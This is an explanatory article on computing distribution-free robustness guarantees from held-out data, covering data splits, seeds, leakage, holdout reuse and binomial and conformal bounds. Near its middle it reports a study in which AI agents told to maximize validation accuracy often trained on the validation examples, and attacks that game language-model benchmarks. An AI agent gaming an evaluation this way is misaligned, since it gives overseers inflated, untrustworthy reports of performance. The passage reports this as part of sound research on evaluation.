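# Distribution-free robustness guarantees from held-out data, and why to repeat them over random splits and seeds

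## What a guarantee from held-out data says

A classifier is robust around an input if small changes to that input leave its prediction unchanged. Neural networks often lack this robustness, and a change too slight for a person to see can be enough to alter their predictions. Researchers can measure robustness one example at a time, but anyone who deploys a classifier cares about examples that nobody has measured yet. A distribution-free robustness guarantee uses measurements on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training, to put an upper limit on the share of future examples around which the classifier will not be robust. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data distribution.

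### 990 images out of 1,000

Suppose an engineer has an image classifier and 1,000 images. For each image, she looks for a perturbation of size r or less (say, a change of at most r to every pixel) that changes the predicted class. She finds one for ten images, and none exists for the other 990. An image's robustness radius is the distance to the nearest altered image with a different prediction, so 990 of the images have a radius larger than r. The procedure that measures the radius is called a robustness oracle. It may be an attack that searches for a change in prediction or a formal verifier that proves none exists. An image whose prediction can be changed within r is a violation, and the violation rate is the probability that a new image is a violation. These definitions don't use the true labels, so a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog counts as robust on that image if it predicts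 "dog" under every perturbation of size r or less.

If the 1,000 images are held-out data, 1% is a fair estimate of the chance that image 1,001 is a violation, but it is not a guarantee. In *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, Blohm (2025) analyzes much the same situation, where each observation of a system is either safe or unsafe. The fraction of unsafe observations approaches the true probability as the sample grows, but it may lie above or below that probability, and a guarantee requires an upper bound.

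If the engineer trained the classifier on those 1,000 images, the score of 990 isn't even a reliable estimate of how robust it is on new images. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it does well on the training images, and adversarial training, the standard way to make a network robust, does the same with attacked versions of those images. The score may then reflect only how well the network was fitted to these images and the inputs near them, and it was never fitted to image 1,001.

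The gap between training and test scores can be large. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a network that classified the whole training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, correctly even under attack. On test images, its accuracy under attack was 47%, about 50 points lower. (Accuracy under attack is stricter than the stability in the engineer's case, since the prediction must also be correct.) The gap was small in the same experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where accuracy under attack was around 90%. We therefore can't determine the size of the gap from the training score alone.

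Longer training does not close the gap between training and test robustness either. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at pass 108 and then declined, while its robust error on the training images kept falling. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still lists this gap among the field's persistent challenges.

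### Three splits, and what "drawn alike" means

The remedy is to divide the data into three splits. The engineer fits the model on the training split. She then computes the guarantee from the held-out verification split, which many papers call the calibration or validation set. She keeps the test split out of both steps and uses it to check whether the guarantee holds. This check is useful even when the theorem is valid, because real data and software can violate the theorem's conditions without anyone noticing.

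Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) use all three in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, their paper on PAG robustness. They trained five copies of each network, each time leaving out a different fifth of the training data. They used the left-out fifth to compute a lower bound on the network's robustness radius at each level of prediction confidence. They then checked the bound on 10,000 test images that had not been used to train the network or compute the bound.

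The split matters because it preserves exchangeability. Examples are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. If the 1,000 verification images and image 1,001 are exchangeable, image 1,001 is no more likely to be a violation than any of the others. Training on the 1,000 would break this symmetry, because the model would have been fitted to those images but not to image 1,001. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), a textbook on methods of this kind, gives the formal reason for the split: once the training data are separate, one can treat the fitted model as a fixed function, and applying a fixed function to exchangeable examples gives exchangeable results.

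Examples drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, and this is the case most people have in mind. Examples drawn without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, but they are not independent.

"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee is valid for any data distribution, provided the held-out and future examples come from the same one. The images may be photographs or X-rays, and violations may cluster in one part of the input space or be scattered across it. The training data need not come from that distribution, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out for a closely related method, so an engineer can get a guarantee for any model she is given. The guarantee also holds for bad models, although a fragile classifier gets a poor bound.

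Every image in the verification split is one fewer for training. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) treats how to divide the data as a trade-off between a more accurate model and a more accurate guarantee.

### Two layers of probability

Suppose the classifier's true violation rate is 2%, twice what the engineer observed. A verification split of 1,000 images would then contain 20 violations on average, but about one split in a hundred would contain ten or fewer. From such a split alone, the engineer could not tell that her estimate was at most half the true rate.

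This is why a guarantee needs two numbers. The tolerance, ε, is the largest violation rate on future examples that the guarantee allows. The failure probability, δ, is the chance, over draws of the verification split, that the guarantee is false. If 990 of 1,000 images are robust, a standard binomial bound gives a tolerance of about 1.7% at a failure probability of 5%, or about 2% at a failure probability of 1%. With a fixed set of images, the engineer can lower one number only by raising the other.

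δ describes how often engineers who follow the same recipe end up with a false bound. Once the engineer has drawn her images and computed her bound, it is either true of her classifier or false. People often confuse δ with ε and read "δ = 5%" as a 5% chance that the next image flips, which is the chance that ε bounds.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses the same structure outside image classification. It takes certificates for single examples, computes the fraction of a held-out set that earns one, and subtracts a margin. The resulting claim covers the whole population and holds with a chosen probability over the draw of the held-out set. In their main experiments with an attack as oracle, Blohm and colleagues set ε to one in 10,000 and δ to one in 100. Because ε was so small, they needed a sample of nearly a million images.

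A marginal guarantee has no δ. It holds on average over verification splits, so a particular split may miss the target. A split-conditional guarantee holds for all but a fraction δ of verification splits. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the marginal average as taken over both the future example and the calibration set. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, describes the stronger, split-conditional kind as conditional on the validation data. The literature also calls this kind PAC, for "probably approximately correct", or training-conditional, which is confusing because the "training" data are the held-out data.

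Exchangeable data are enough for a marginal guarantee but not for a split-conditional one. Suppose the engineer has a pool of exactly 1,001 images in shuffled order, 11 of them violations. The shuffling makes the images exchangeable. Before she looks at any of them, the last one has a chance of 11 in 1,001, about 1.1%, of being a violation, and a marginal guarantee of that figure is correct. She then measures the first 1,000 and finds ten violations, so the last image is certain to be the eleventh. The 1.1% is correct as an average over shuffles but useless for her split. This cannot happen when images are drawn independently from one distribution, because the images she has measured then have no influence on the next one. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore prove their marginal results for exchangeable data but assume independent draws for their split-conditional ones. The PAG theorem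 also gives a split-conditional guarantee and assumes independent draws.

### Seeds, models and training procedures

Papers tend to use "the seed" for three different random seeds. The split seed fixes how the data is partitioned. The training seed fixes the training run, including the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. The sampling seed fixes the random perturbations or noise used in the measurement.

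A new sampling seed leaves the engineer's classifier and images unchanged, but a randomised attack may find two flips that it missed before, lowering her count from 990 to 988. A new training seed gives her a different classifier, with a different violation rate. A new split seed changes the training images, and therefore the classifier, as well as the images she measures it on.

Blohm and colleagues varied more than one of these. They used five partitions, which changed both the split and the training run. For each trained network, they then repeated the verification three to five times with different random seeds. The verification draws its sample by adding random noise to held-out images, so these repeats show how much the result depends on the noise. They add no new images, and in general, repeating with a new seed can expose a source of variance but doesn't add data.

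Which seeds are worth varying depends on the claim. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, separate two questions that researchers often treat as one: how well a particular fitted model performs, and how well the training procedure performs on average over the training sets and random seeds it might receive. A held-out score for one fitted model answers only the first question, though a researcher may use it to support a broader claim, such as that logistic regression does well on some problem. A hospital that has bought a classifier needs the answer to the first question. Researchers who propose a new way to train classifiers are making a claim about the second, even if they don't state it that way.

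The engineer's guarantee is about one trained model. If she retrains with a new seed, the guarantee does not carry over to the new model, even if the code is the same. Luo and Barber note that held-out data make it easy to evaluate a single model. They also prove that a test that can only run the training procedure and look at the results cannot settle much about the procedure itself without many times more data than one training run uses. A few training seeds on a single dataset fall far short of that amount.

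### Compared with a proof and with a benchmark score

A formal verifier can prove that no perturbation of size r changes the prediction for a particular image. The proof involves no sampling and has no failure probability, but it applies only to that image. A held-out guarantee covers the whole population of future images but allows a fraction ε of them to fail, without identifying which ones.

Blohm and colleagues observe that a classifier can keep its prediction around every possible input only if it gives the same answer everywhere, because any boundary between two classes has inputs right beside it. A more sensible goal for a proof is robustness wherever the classifier is confident, but the formal methods they review could establish this only for networks with at most a few hundred parameters. Verifiers keep developing, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still compare them on scalability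 and speed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Held-out data alone cannot give a guarantee about a particular input, which requires a proof or further assumptions. Duchi recounts a result about prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true answer with a given probability. A method that achieved this for each individual input, under every continuous distribution of inputs, would have to return infinitely long intervals most of the time. Proofs and held-out data do combine well, since a verifier can serve as the oracle that measures each of the 1,000 images.

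A benchmark score such as "99% robust on these 1,000 images" applies only to those images, so it needs no assumption about where they came from. Extending it to other images requires an argument, which people who quote benchmark scores usually leave out. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes this distinction for AI benchmarks in general. As the trade outlet ExecutiveGov summarizes it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. A held-out guarantee, like generalized accuracy, concerns the broader population, and it adds an upper limit on the violation rate with a known chance of being wrong.

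### The order of the work

To get from a pile of data to a guarantee that she can defend, the engineer proceeds as follows.

1. Divide the data into training, verification and test splits, and keep the verification split out of every decision about the model.
2. Fit the model on the training split, then freeze it.
3. Measure the robustness radius of each verification example and compute the bound, first for a single perturbation size and then for every level of prediction confidence at once.
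4. Repeat the work with other seeds, recording which kind of seed changed.
5. Combine the repeats without counting the same examples as new evidence.
6. Compare the guarantee with the violations that actually occur on the test split.
7. Find out whether the data that the model meets in use still resemble the held-out data, and weaken or withdraw the guarantee if they do not.

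## Dividing the data and protecting the verification split

Suppose the engineer now has 10,000 images. She sets 2,000 aside as the test split and must divide the other 8,000 between training and verification. The table shows how the binomial bound, at a failure probability of 5%, tightens as the verification split grows. It assumes that 1% of the verification images are violations at every split size.

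| Verification images | Training images left | Violations found | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7,500 | 5 | 2.09% |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 10 | 1.69% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 20 | 1.45% |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 1.30% |

The assumption becomes less plausible further down the table. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 verification images lowers the bound by 0.15 percentage points but removes a third of the training images. If the classifier trained on the remaining 4,000 images had 1.2% violations instead of 1%, the bound would be about 1.5%, which is higher than with 2,000 verification images.

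Prediction intervals involve the same trade-off. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* that with too few training examples the model fits poorly and the intervals are wide, and with too few held-out examples the result varies a lot from one split to the next. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* shows that the best ratio depends on the learning algorithm, so the equal split many researchers use is not optimal in general. It also gives a way to estimate the best ratio from a subsample.

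Others choose the ratio by trial. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), which predicts how brain volumes change over time, the researchers compared calibration shares from 1% to 30% of the training data on a separate held-out set and chose 20%, or 414 subjects. An engineer who tries several sizes and keeps whichever gives the best bound lacks the protection of a separate set, because she has chosen the bound using the data that are supposed to support it.

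### One split, folds or repeated splits

One random split is enough for a single model that will be deployed. The theorem requires only one frozen classifier and one verification split, and a more elaborate design does not strengthen its guarantee.

With k folds, the engineer divides the data into k equal parts and trains k models, each on all but one part, which becomes that model's verification split. Each image appears in exactly one verification split. She gets a separate bound for each model, so if she deploys the third model, only the third bound applies. Blohm and colleagues ran their five folds twice per architecture, once with standard training and once with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Any two models from a five-fold design share three quarters of their training images, so they are far from independent.

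With repeated random splits, she can choose the number of repeats and the split sizes separately, but the verification splits overlap. If she draws 2,000 verification images from the same 8,000 each time, two draws share 500 images on average, and some images may never be drawn.

Researchers who compare training methods have a stronger reason to repeat their experiments over random splits. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation published between 1981 and 2024. One recurring complaint was that model rankings change with the split.

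### Rare classes and related images

Stratifying means drawing the split so that each class has the same share of every part as it has of the whole. If 1% of the images show some rare condition, a verification split of 1,000 should contain about ten of them. A plain random draw will sometimes contain only four, which stratifying prevents. The images are then no longer independent draws, because the class counts are fixed in advance. If those counts match the population, fixing them only reduces the variation that the binomial bound already allows for. If every class is instead given an equal share, the bound describes a mix of images that the classifier will not be used on.

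Related images cause more trouble. Suppose the 10,000 images are X-rays of 1,000 patients, with ten X-rays per patient. If the engineer assigns X-rays at random, almost every patient in the verification split also appears in the training split. The classifier has then been trained on X-rays of those patients, but not on X-rays of the patients who will arrive next year. She should assign all of a patient's X-rays to the same split, and likewise keep pages of one document or near-duplicate photographs together. Dhar and colleagues also list dependence between partitions among the field's recurring concerns.

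Keeping each patient's X-rays in one split prevents leakage between splits, but X-rays within the verification split are still related. Suppose it holds 1,000 X-rays of 100 patients, and all ten violations come from one patient. Counting X-rays gives ten violations in 1,000 and a bound of 1.7%. If each patient's X-rays either all violate or all pass, the effective count is one violation in 100, and the bound is 4.7%. Using one X-ray per patient is the safe choice.

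The nearly one million images in the PAG attack runs were noisy copies of held-out images, which is an unusual form of relatedness. A CIFAR-10 fold holds 10,000 images, so each was copied about 99 times on average. The copies were drawn independently, but from a distribution around the fold's images rather than the one the images came from. Blohm and colleagues say this may make the guarantee less strict in practice than in theory.

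### A leak through a shared random stream

A split can be clean when it is made and still leak later. Beskorovainyi (2026) describes such a case in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, which compares two releases of Ru-Jev, a model that chooses among options its user supplies. Ru-Jev was trained on thirteen Russian-language tasks, and a script cut a validation slice from each task in turn.

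The script used one random number generator for everything. For the new release, Beskorovainyi added alternative wordings for some labels, and choosing among them used extra random numbers. Every later task therefore started at a different point in the random sequence and was partitioned differently. As a result, 90.3% of the new validation rows for the task of judging whether sentences are acceptable had been in the earlier release's training data. The figure was 89.4% for a reasoning task, 47.2% for review ratings and 21.6% for toxicity. The acceptability task's validation slice was a tenth of its data, so a completely fresh draw would also produce an overlap of about 90%.

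Neither release had trained on its own validation rows. The leak appeared when Beskorovainyi scored both on the new ones. On acceptability the old release got 0.909 and the new one 0.647, which looked like a serious regression. But the old release was mostly answering questions it had trained on, and on rows that were new to it, it scored 0.650. (All three scores include some mislabeled rows, which Beskorovainyi found later.)

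The fix is to give each task its own generator, with a seed derived from the task's name, so that a change to one task can't affect another. Beskorovainyi checked this by rebuilding the old release's data and confirming that six tasks whose options had never changed kept the same validation rows. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) similarly uses one master seed to generate a separate seed for each architecture, run and source of randomness.

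Even with a separate seed for each task, adding images to a task changes its partition, because the shuffle runs over a longer list. The engineer can avoid this by computing each image's split from a fixed identifier, such as the patient number. In either case, she should count the overlap between the old training data and the new verification split before comparing two models.

Leaks can also enter through the processing steps before and after the model. Anything the engineer fits to data, such as a rule for normalizing brightness or a correction to the confidence scores, should be fitted using only the training split. *CAUSALGUARD* (2026), a method for estimating treatment effects, derives every weight, model and preliminary bound from the training split alone, so the calibration scores remain exchangeable with future ones.

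### Retraining on all the data

Once the engineer has her bound, she may want to retrain on all 8,000 images, including those in the verification split. The bound does not carry over to the retrained model, even though more data usually gives a better model. She would also have no held-out images left for computing a new bound.

Barber and colleagues show that a similar step can fail badly for prediction intervals. The jackknife fits the model n times, leaving out one example each time and recording the error on it. It then fits a final model to all n examples and puts an interval around each prediction, wide enough to cover a share 1−α of the recorded errors. Barber and colleagues construct a case in which the interval never contains the true answer. They use a learning algorithm whose models are always less accurate with n examples than with n−1, so the recorded errors are too small for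 the final model. That algorithm is contrived, but the jackknife also had extremely poor coverage in their simulations of ordinary least squares when the number of examples was close to the number of input variables.

Their alternative, the jackknife+, builds its interval from the n leave-one-out models instead of a final model. Each model makes a prediction for the new input, and the method subtracts and adds the error recorded for that model's left-out example. This gives n lower ends and n upper ends. The interval runs from roughly the α quantile of the lower ends to the 1−α quantile of the upper ends. It widens if the models disagree about the new input.

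For any data distribution, the jackknife+ interval contains the true answer with probability at least 1−2α, provided the order of the training data doesn't affect the fitted model. Aiming for 90% coverage (α = 0.1) therefore guarantees only 80%. Barber and colleagues prove that the factor of two cannot be removed without further assumptions, although coverage in practice is usually close to 1−α. A more conservative variant guarantees 1−α, but its intervals tend to be too wide.

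With 8,000 images, the jackknife+ needs 8,000 training runs, which is infeasible for most neural networks. CV+ uses k folds and needs only k runs, but its coverage guarantee is weaker by at most √(2/n), or 1.6 percentage points here. The older cross-conformal method also uses folds, and keeps every candidate answer that is not too unusual compared with the held-out errors. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the cross-conformal set always lies inside the CV+ interval, so its coverage guarantees also hold for CV+.

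These are marginal guarantees. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) examines which methods also have a split-conditional guarantee. A single split has one. With α at 10%, δ at 5% and 2,000 held-out examples, the paper's formula limits the miss rate to 12.7%. CV+ also has one if the folds are large, but its limit starts from 2α. With five folds of 2,000 and the same α and δ, the limit is 26.8%. The jackknife+ has no such guarantee without further assumptions. For large samples, some learning algorithms make it cover almost nothing on about a fraction α of datasets and almost everything on the rest.

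These methods don't give a bound for the engineer's retrained classifier, because their intervals combine k or n models, and a robustness radius is a property of one model. She can deploy the frozen classifier with its bound, or retrain it and collect new images for a new bound.

### Choosing a model on the verification split

The engineer can spoil the bound by using the verification images to choose a classifier, even if she never trains on them. Suppose she measures ten classifiers, each with a true violation rate of 5%, on the same 1,000 images. Each observed rate is correct on average and typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. The lowest of the ten is too low on average, at just under 4% if the errors are independent.

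She picks that classifier. With 40 violations in 1,000, the usual formula gives a bound of 5.2%, barely above the true rate, and with 38 or fewer the bound is below the true rate. The bound falls below the true rate less than 5% of the time for one classifier chosen in advance, as guaranteed, but about 36% of the time for the best of ten.

The same thing happens when she uses the verification split to choose a confidence threshold, a stopping point for training or a training seed. Choosing a seed this way is especially tempting because robustness can vary so much between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that whether an unusually robust seed remains so on new inputs depends heavily on the dataset. Beskorovainyi used one validation split to choose among four training checkpoints and to adjust the confidence scores, and describes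 accuracy figures from that split as optimistic for this reason.

Choosing among classifiers on the same held-out data does more harm when their errors are independent. Ten similar classifiers fail on many of the same images, so luck inflates the best score less. Mania and colleagues proved in 2019 that reuse does less harm when the candidates' predictions mostly agree, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). An engineer can't count on this unless she has measured the agreement.

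### Paying for the choice

The simplest remedy is for the engineer to choose a classifier on one set of images and compute the bound on another that she has never used. If she has only 1,000 images in total, an even split leaves 500 for the bound, and a classifier with a true rate of 5% will typically get a bound of about 6.9%.

She can also keep all 1,000 images and divide δ by the number of candidates. Each of the ten bounds then has a failure probability of 0.5%, and the chance that any of them is false is at most 5%, so she can choose the best classifier and still use its bound. With 40 violations the bound is about 5.9%, so in this example dividing δ loosens the bound less than a fresh split would. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates: for a thousand, 40 violations would give about 7%. The count must include every candidate she looked at, even those she discarded at once.

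*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a general procedure. The engineer lists the candidate settings and chooses the violation rate she will tolerate. For each setting, she computes how likely she would be to see as few violations as she did if the true rate were above that tolerance. She keeps the settings for which this probability is low enough, after correcting for the number of candidates. With probability 1−δ, all the settings she keeps are within the tolerance, so she can pick the most accurate one, even if she measures accuracy on the same images. If no setting qualifies, she gets no guarantee.

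Dividing δ is one valid correction. Another is fixed-sequence testing, which is less strict when the engineer can guess which settings are safest. Suppose the classifier may decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, and a violation is an answered image that a perturbation can flip. A higher threshold means fewer answers and fewer violations. She tests the thresholds from highest to lowest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. She must fix this order before looking at the verification data. With a tolerance of 5% and 1,000 images, each threshold passes if it has 38 violations or fewer, whereas the limit would be 32 if she divided δ among ten thresholds.

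Both corrections assume that she knows the candidates in advance. But she may look at one classifier's score, think of an improvement, and train the next. Her tenth classifier then depends on the verification images through the first nine scores. If those scores had been different, she would have trained other classifiers, which dividing δ by ten does not account for. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) address this adaptive reuse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*.

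The reusable holdout lets the analyst do anything with the training data but query the held-out data only through an algorithm. One version, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the two sets. If the averages are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, she gets the holdout average with random noise added. Because these answers reveal so little about the held-out data, the number of questions the holdout can answer is exponential in its size, as long as the number of times the analyst has overfitted is at most quadratic in that size.

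A second argument in the same paper is easier to apply by hand. If everything the engineer has learned from the verification split fits into k bits, it could have led her to at most 2ᵏ classifiers, so she can divide δ by 2ᵏ. Bertran and colleagues use a version in which the researcher submits models one at a time and is told only whether each one beats the best so far. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories. Because the margin of error depends on the logarithm of that number, it grows only from 2.4 points at the first model to 4.7 at the seventh improvement, with 5,000 validation examples and a δ of 5%. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that modify themselves and reuse a benchmark to decide which changes to keep, spreading δ across all possible histories of decisions.

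### How much reuse has hurt in practice

In theory, a benchmark should become less reliable after years of reuse, and in the late 2010s researchers tested whether this had happened. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger image collection, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models kept their order, and Fregonara and colleagues report that a shift in the data largely explains the drops. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests. Bertran and colleagues report that the comparison showed little sign of substantial overfitting.

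More recently, Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings and compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a validation set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 cases the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model had the same advantage, the rankings stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of neighbors changed places.

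That is reassuring for people who run leaderboards, because a ranking stays the same if every score rises by about the same amount. It is much less reassuring for the engineer, because her bound is on the violation rate itself. With ten violations in 1,000 images, her bound is 0.7 points above her observed rate, and most of the inflations measured on the language tasks were at least that large. Random search is also a mild form of reuse, because no trial depends on earlier results. Fregonara and colleagues expect that methods that learn from earlier trials could overfit more.

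AI agents now do this kind of tuning too, and Bertran and colleagues tested whether they overfit the validation set. On eight datasets, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus tried up to several hundred times to improve a model, seeing only a score each time. Their validation scores stayed close to their scores on data they had never queried. Bertran and colleagues suggest that good strategies are simple and carry little information about particular validation examples. A new agent given a 32-token summary of the strategy roughly matched the original agent in 38 of 41 cases.

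In some tasks with smaller validation sets or noisy labels, they then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The agents had often trained on the validation examples.

Limiting feedback to scores doesn't always prevent this kind of harm. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes attacks on four language-model benchmarks. The attacks used only restricted leaderboard feedback, yet they produced winners on the reused test set that did not win on held-out data. In the score-only experiments, Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace instead of relying on instructions to protect them. The agents could reach the examples only through a program that returned a score.

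## Computing a bound from one verification split

The engineer has frozen her classifier and made every decision about it without using the 1,000 verification images. She can now either choose a perturbation size and bound the share of future images that fail at that size, or choose the largest share that may fail and look for a size that meets that limit.

### Counting violations

Suppose she fixes the size r before looking at the images, and the oracle then reports for each image whether its prediction can flip within r. Call the true violation rate p. The classifier no longer changes and the images are independent draws, so each image is a violation with probability p, whatever happened with the others. The number of violations K among n images then has a binomial distribution:

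P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of n. The data distribution affects the count only through p, so the bound needs no assumption about the distribution's shape. If the oracle is an attack, p is the rate at which that attack finds a flip, and the bound doesn't cover flips that the attack misses.

The simplest case is a split with no violations. This happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. With 1,000 images, a true rate of 1% would produce a clean split about once in 23,000 tries, so the engineer can safely rule it out. A rate of 0.3% would produce one about once in 20. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to δ gives the upper bound:

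1 − δ^(1/n)

For n = 1,000 and δ = 5% this is 0.30%. A handy approximation at this δ is 3/n.

If she finds k violations instead, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer drops to δ. For ten violations it is 1.69%, the figure used earlier. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It falls below the true rate only if, at the true rate, the chance of seeing k or fewer violations is less than δ. A count that low occurs with probability at most δ, whatever the true rate is. Statistical software computes the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution.

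Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that she can work out on a pocket calculator:

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 images and δ = 5%, the two compare as follows.

| Violations in 1,000 | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| 500 | 52.6% | 53.9% |

Hoeffding's margin is 3.9 points in every row because it allows for the most variable case, a rate near one half. Counts of rare events vary much less, so Clopper-Pearson gives a smaller margin for them. The difference is large in robustness work, where violations should be rare. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, notes that no bound on a binomial count can be tighter than Clopper-Pearson unless it is randomized. In Balaji's experiments, two modern alternatives did no better in any of 21 settings.

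Hoeffding's inequality is still useful when each image gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. For example, if the engineer recorded the share of random perturbations that change the model's prediction for each image, the total would not be binomial, but Hoeffding's margin would apply to the average.

### Choosing a radius by rank

Now suppose she fixes the share of failures at 10% and wants a radius that at least 90% of future images will reach. Split conformal prediction provides one. People mostly use it to build sets or ranges of likely answers, but it works for any number computed for each example, including a robustness radius.

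She measures the radius of each verification image and sorts the 1,000 results from smallest to largest. If the 1,000 images and a new image are exchangeable and no two radii are equal, the new radius is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls below the j-th smallest verification radius is therefore j/1,001. She wants this chance to be at most 10%, so she takes j = 100 and reports the 100th smallest radius. The new image's radius is at least that large with probability 901/1,001, just over 90%.

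Most papers use scores for which high is bad and set the threshold at the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where n is the number of held-out examples, α is the allowed miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 images and α = 10%, that is the 901st smallest score. The same image would have the 100th smallest score if low were bad. The formula uses n + 1 to count the new example. With n instead, the threshold would be the 900th score, and the miss rate would be 101/1,001, slightly more than 10%.

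This argument needs only exchangeability, and the guarantee it gives is marginal.

### Why nearly half of all splits fall short

For a particular split, the true coverage (the share of future images that reach the announced radius) will be somewhat above or below 90%. The exact distribution of this coverage is known if the images are independent draws and no two radii are equal. Replacing each radius with the share of future images whose radius is smaller turns the 1,000 radii into independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, whatever their original distribution. The miss rate of the 100th smallest radius is then the 100th smallest of these draws, which follows a Beta distribution. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) uses this argument in a short proof that if the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, its coverage follows Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

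For the engineer, this distribution is Beta(901, 100), with a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. About 48% of splits have a true coverage below 90%, and one in 20 falls below 88.4%, even when the procedure is carried out correctly. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the lower tail determines how often an unlucky split occurs. Anyone who checks such a threshold on test data has to allow for this spread before suspecting an error.

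The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With a 90% target, it is about 3 percentage points for 100 images and 0.3 points for 10,000. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends 1,000 calibration examples because coverage then falls between 88% and 92% in about 96% of splits. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also considers 1,000 sufficient for most purposes. That advice suits a 90% target. If the engineer wanted 99.9% of images to reach the radius, 1,000 examples would give a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, as large as the 0.1% miss rate she was aiming for.

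The guarantee still holds when radii tie, which can happen if the attack tries only a fixed list of perturbation sizes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage is then at least as good as the Beta distribution implies, so the engineer's radius may be smaller than it needs to be.

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* traces the underlying mathematics to a 1941 paper by Wilks, who showed that the share of a continuous population lying between two ranked observations has a distribution that depends only on their ranks. Wald extended the idea to several variables in 1943, and Tukey to regions of any shape in 1947. Their term for a split-conditional guarantee was "tolerance region".

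### Adjusting the rank

To get a split-conditional guarantee, the engineer announces a slightly smaller radius. Let r₁₀ be the radius that exactly 10% of future images fail to reach. She doesn't know it, but she can work out how likely she is to exceed it. The j-th smallest verification radius lies above r₁₀ only if at most j − 1 of her images fall below r₁₀. Each image does so with probability 10%, so their number is binomial. She therefore takes the largest j for which

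P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ j − 1) ≤ δ

With n = 1,000, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the largest rank that works is j = 85. The probability on the left is then 4.9%, and at j = 86 it would be about 6%. If she announces the 85th smallest radius instead of the 100th, she can claim that at least 90% of future images reach it, and this claim is false for at most 5% of splits. Average coverage rises to 91.5%. The same thesis proves that this rank is the best possible if there are no ties.

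She could also keep the 100th smallest radius and weaken the claim. Using the Beta distribution, again with δ = 5%, she can say that at most 11.6% of future images fall short of that radius. The Hoeffding-type formula that Bian and Barber use would give 13.9%.

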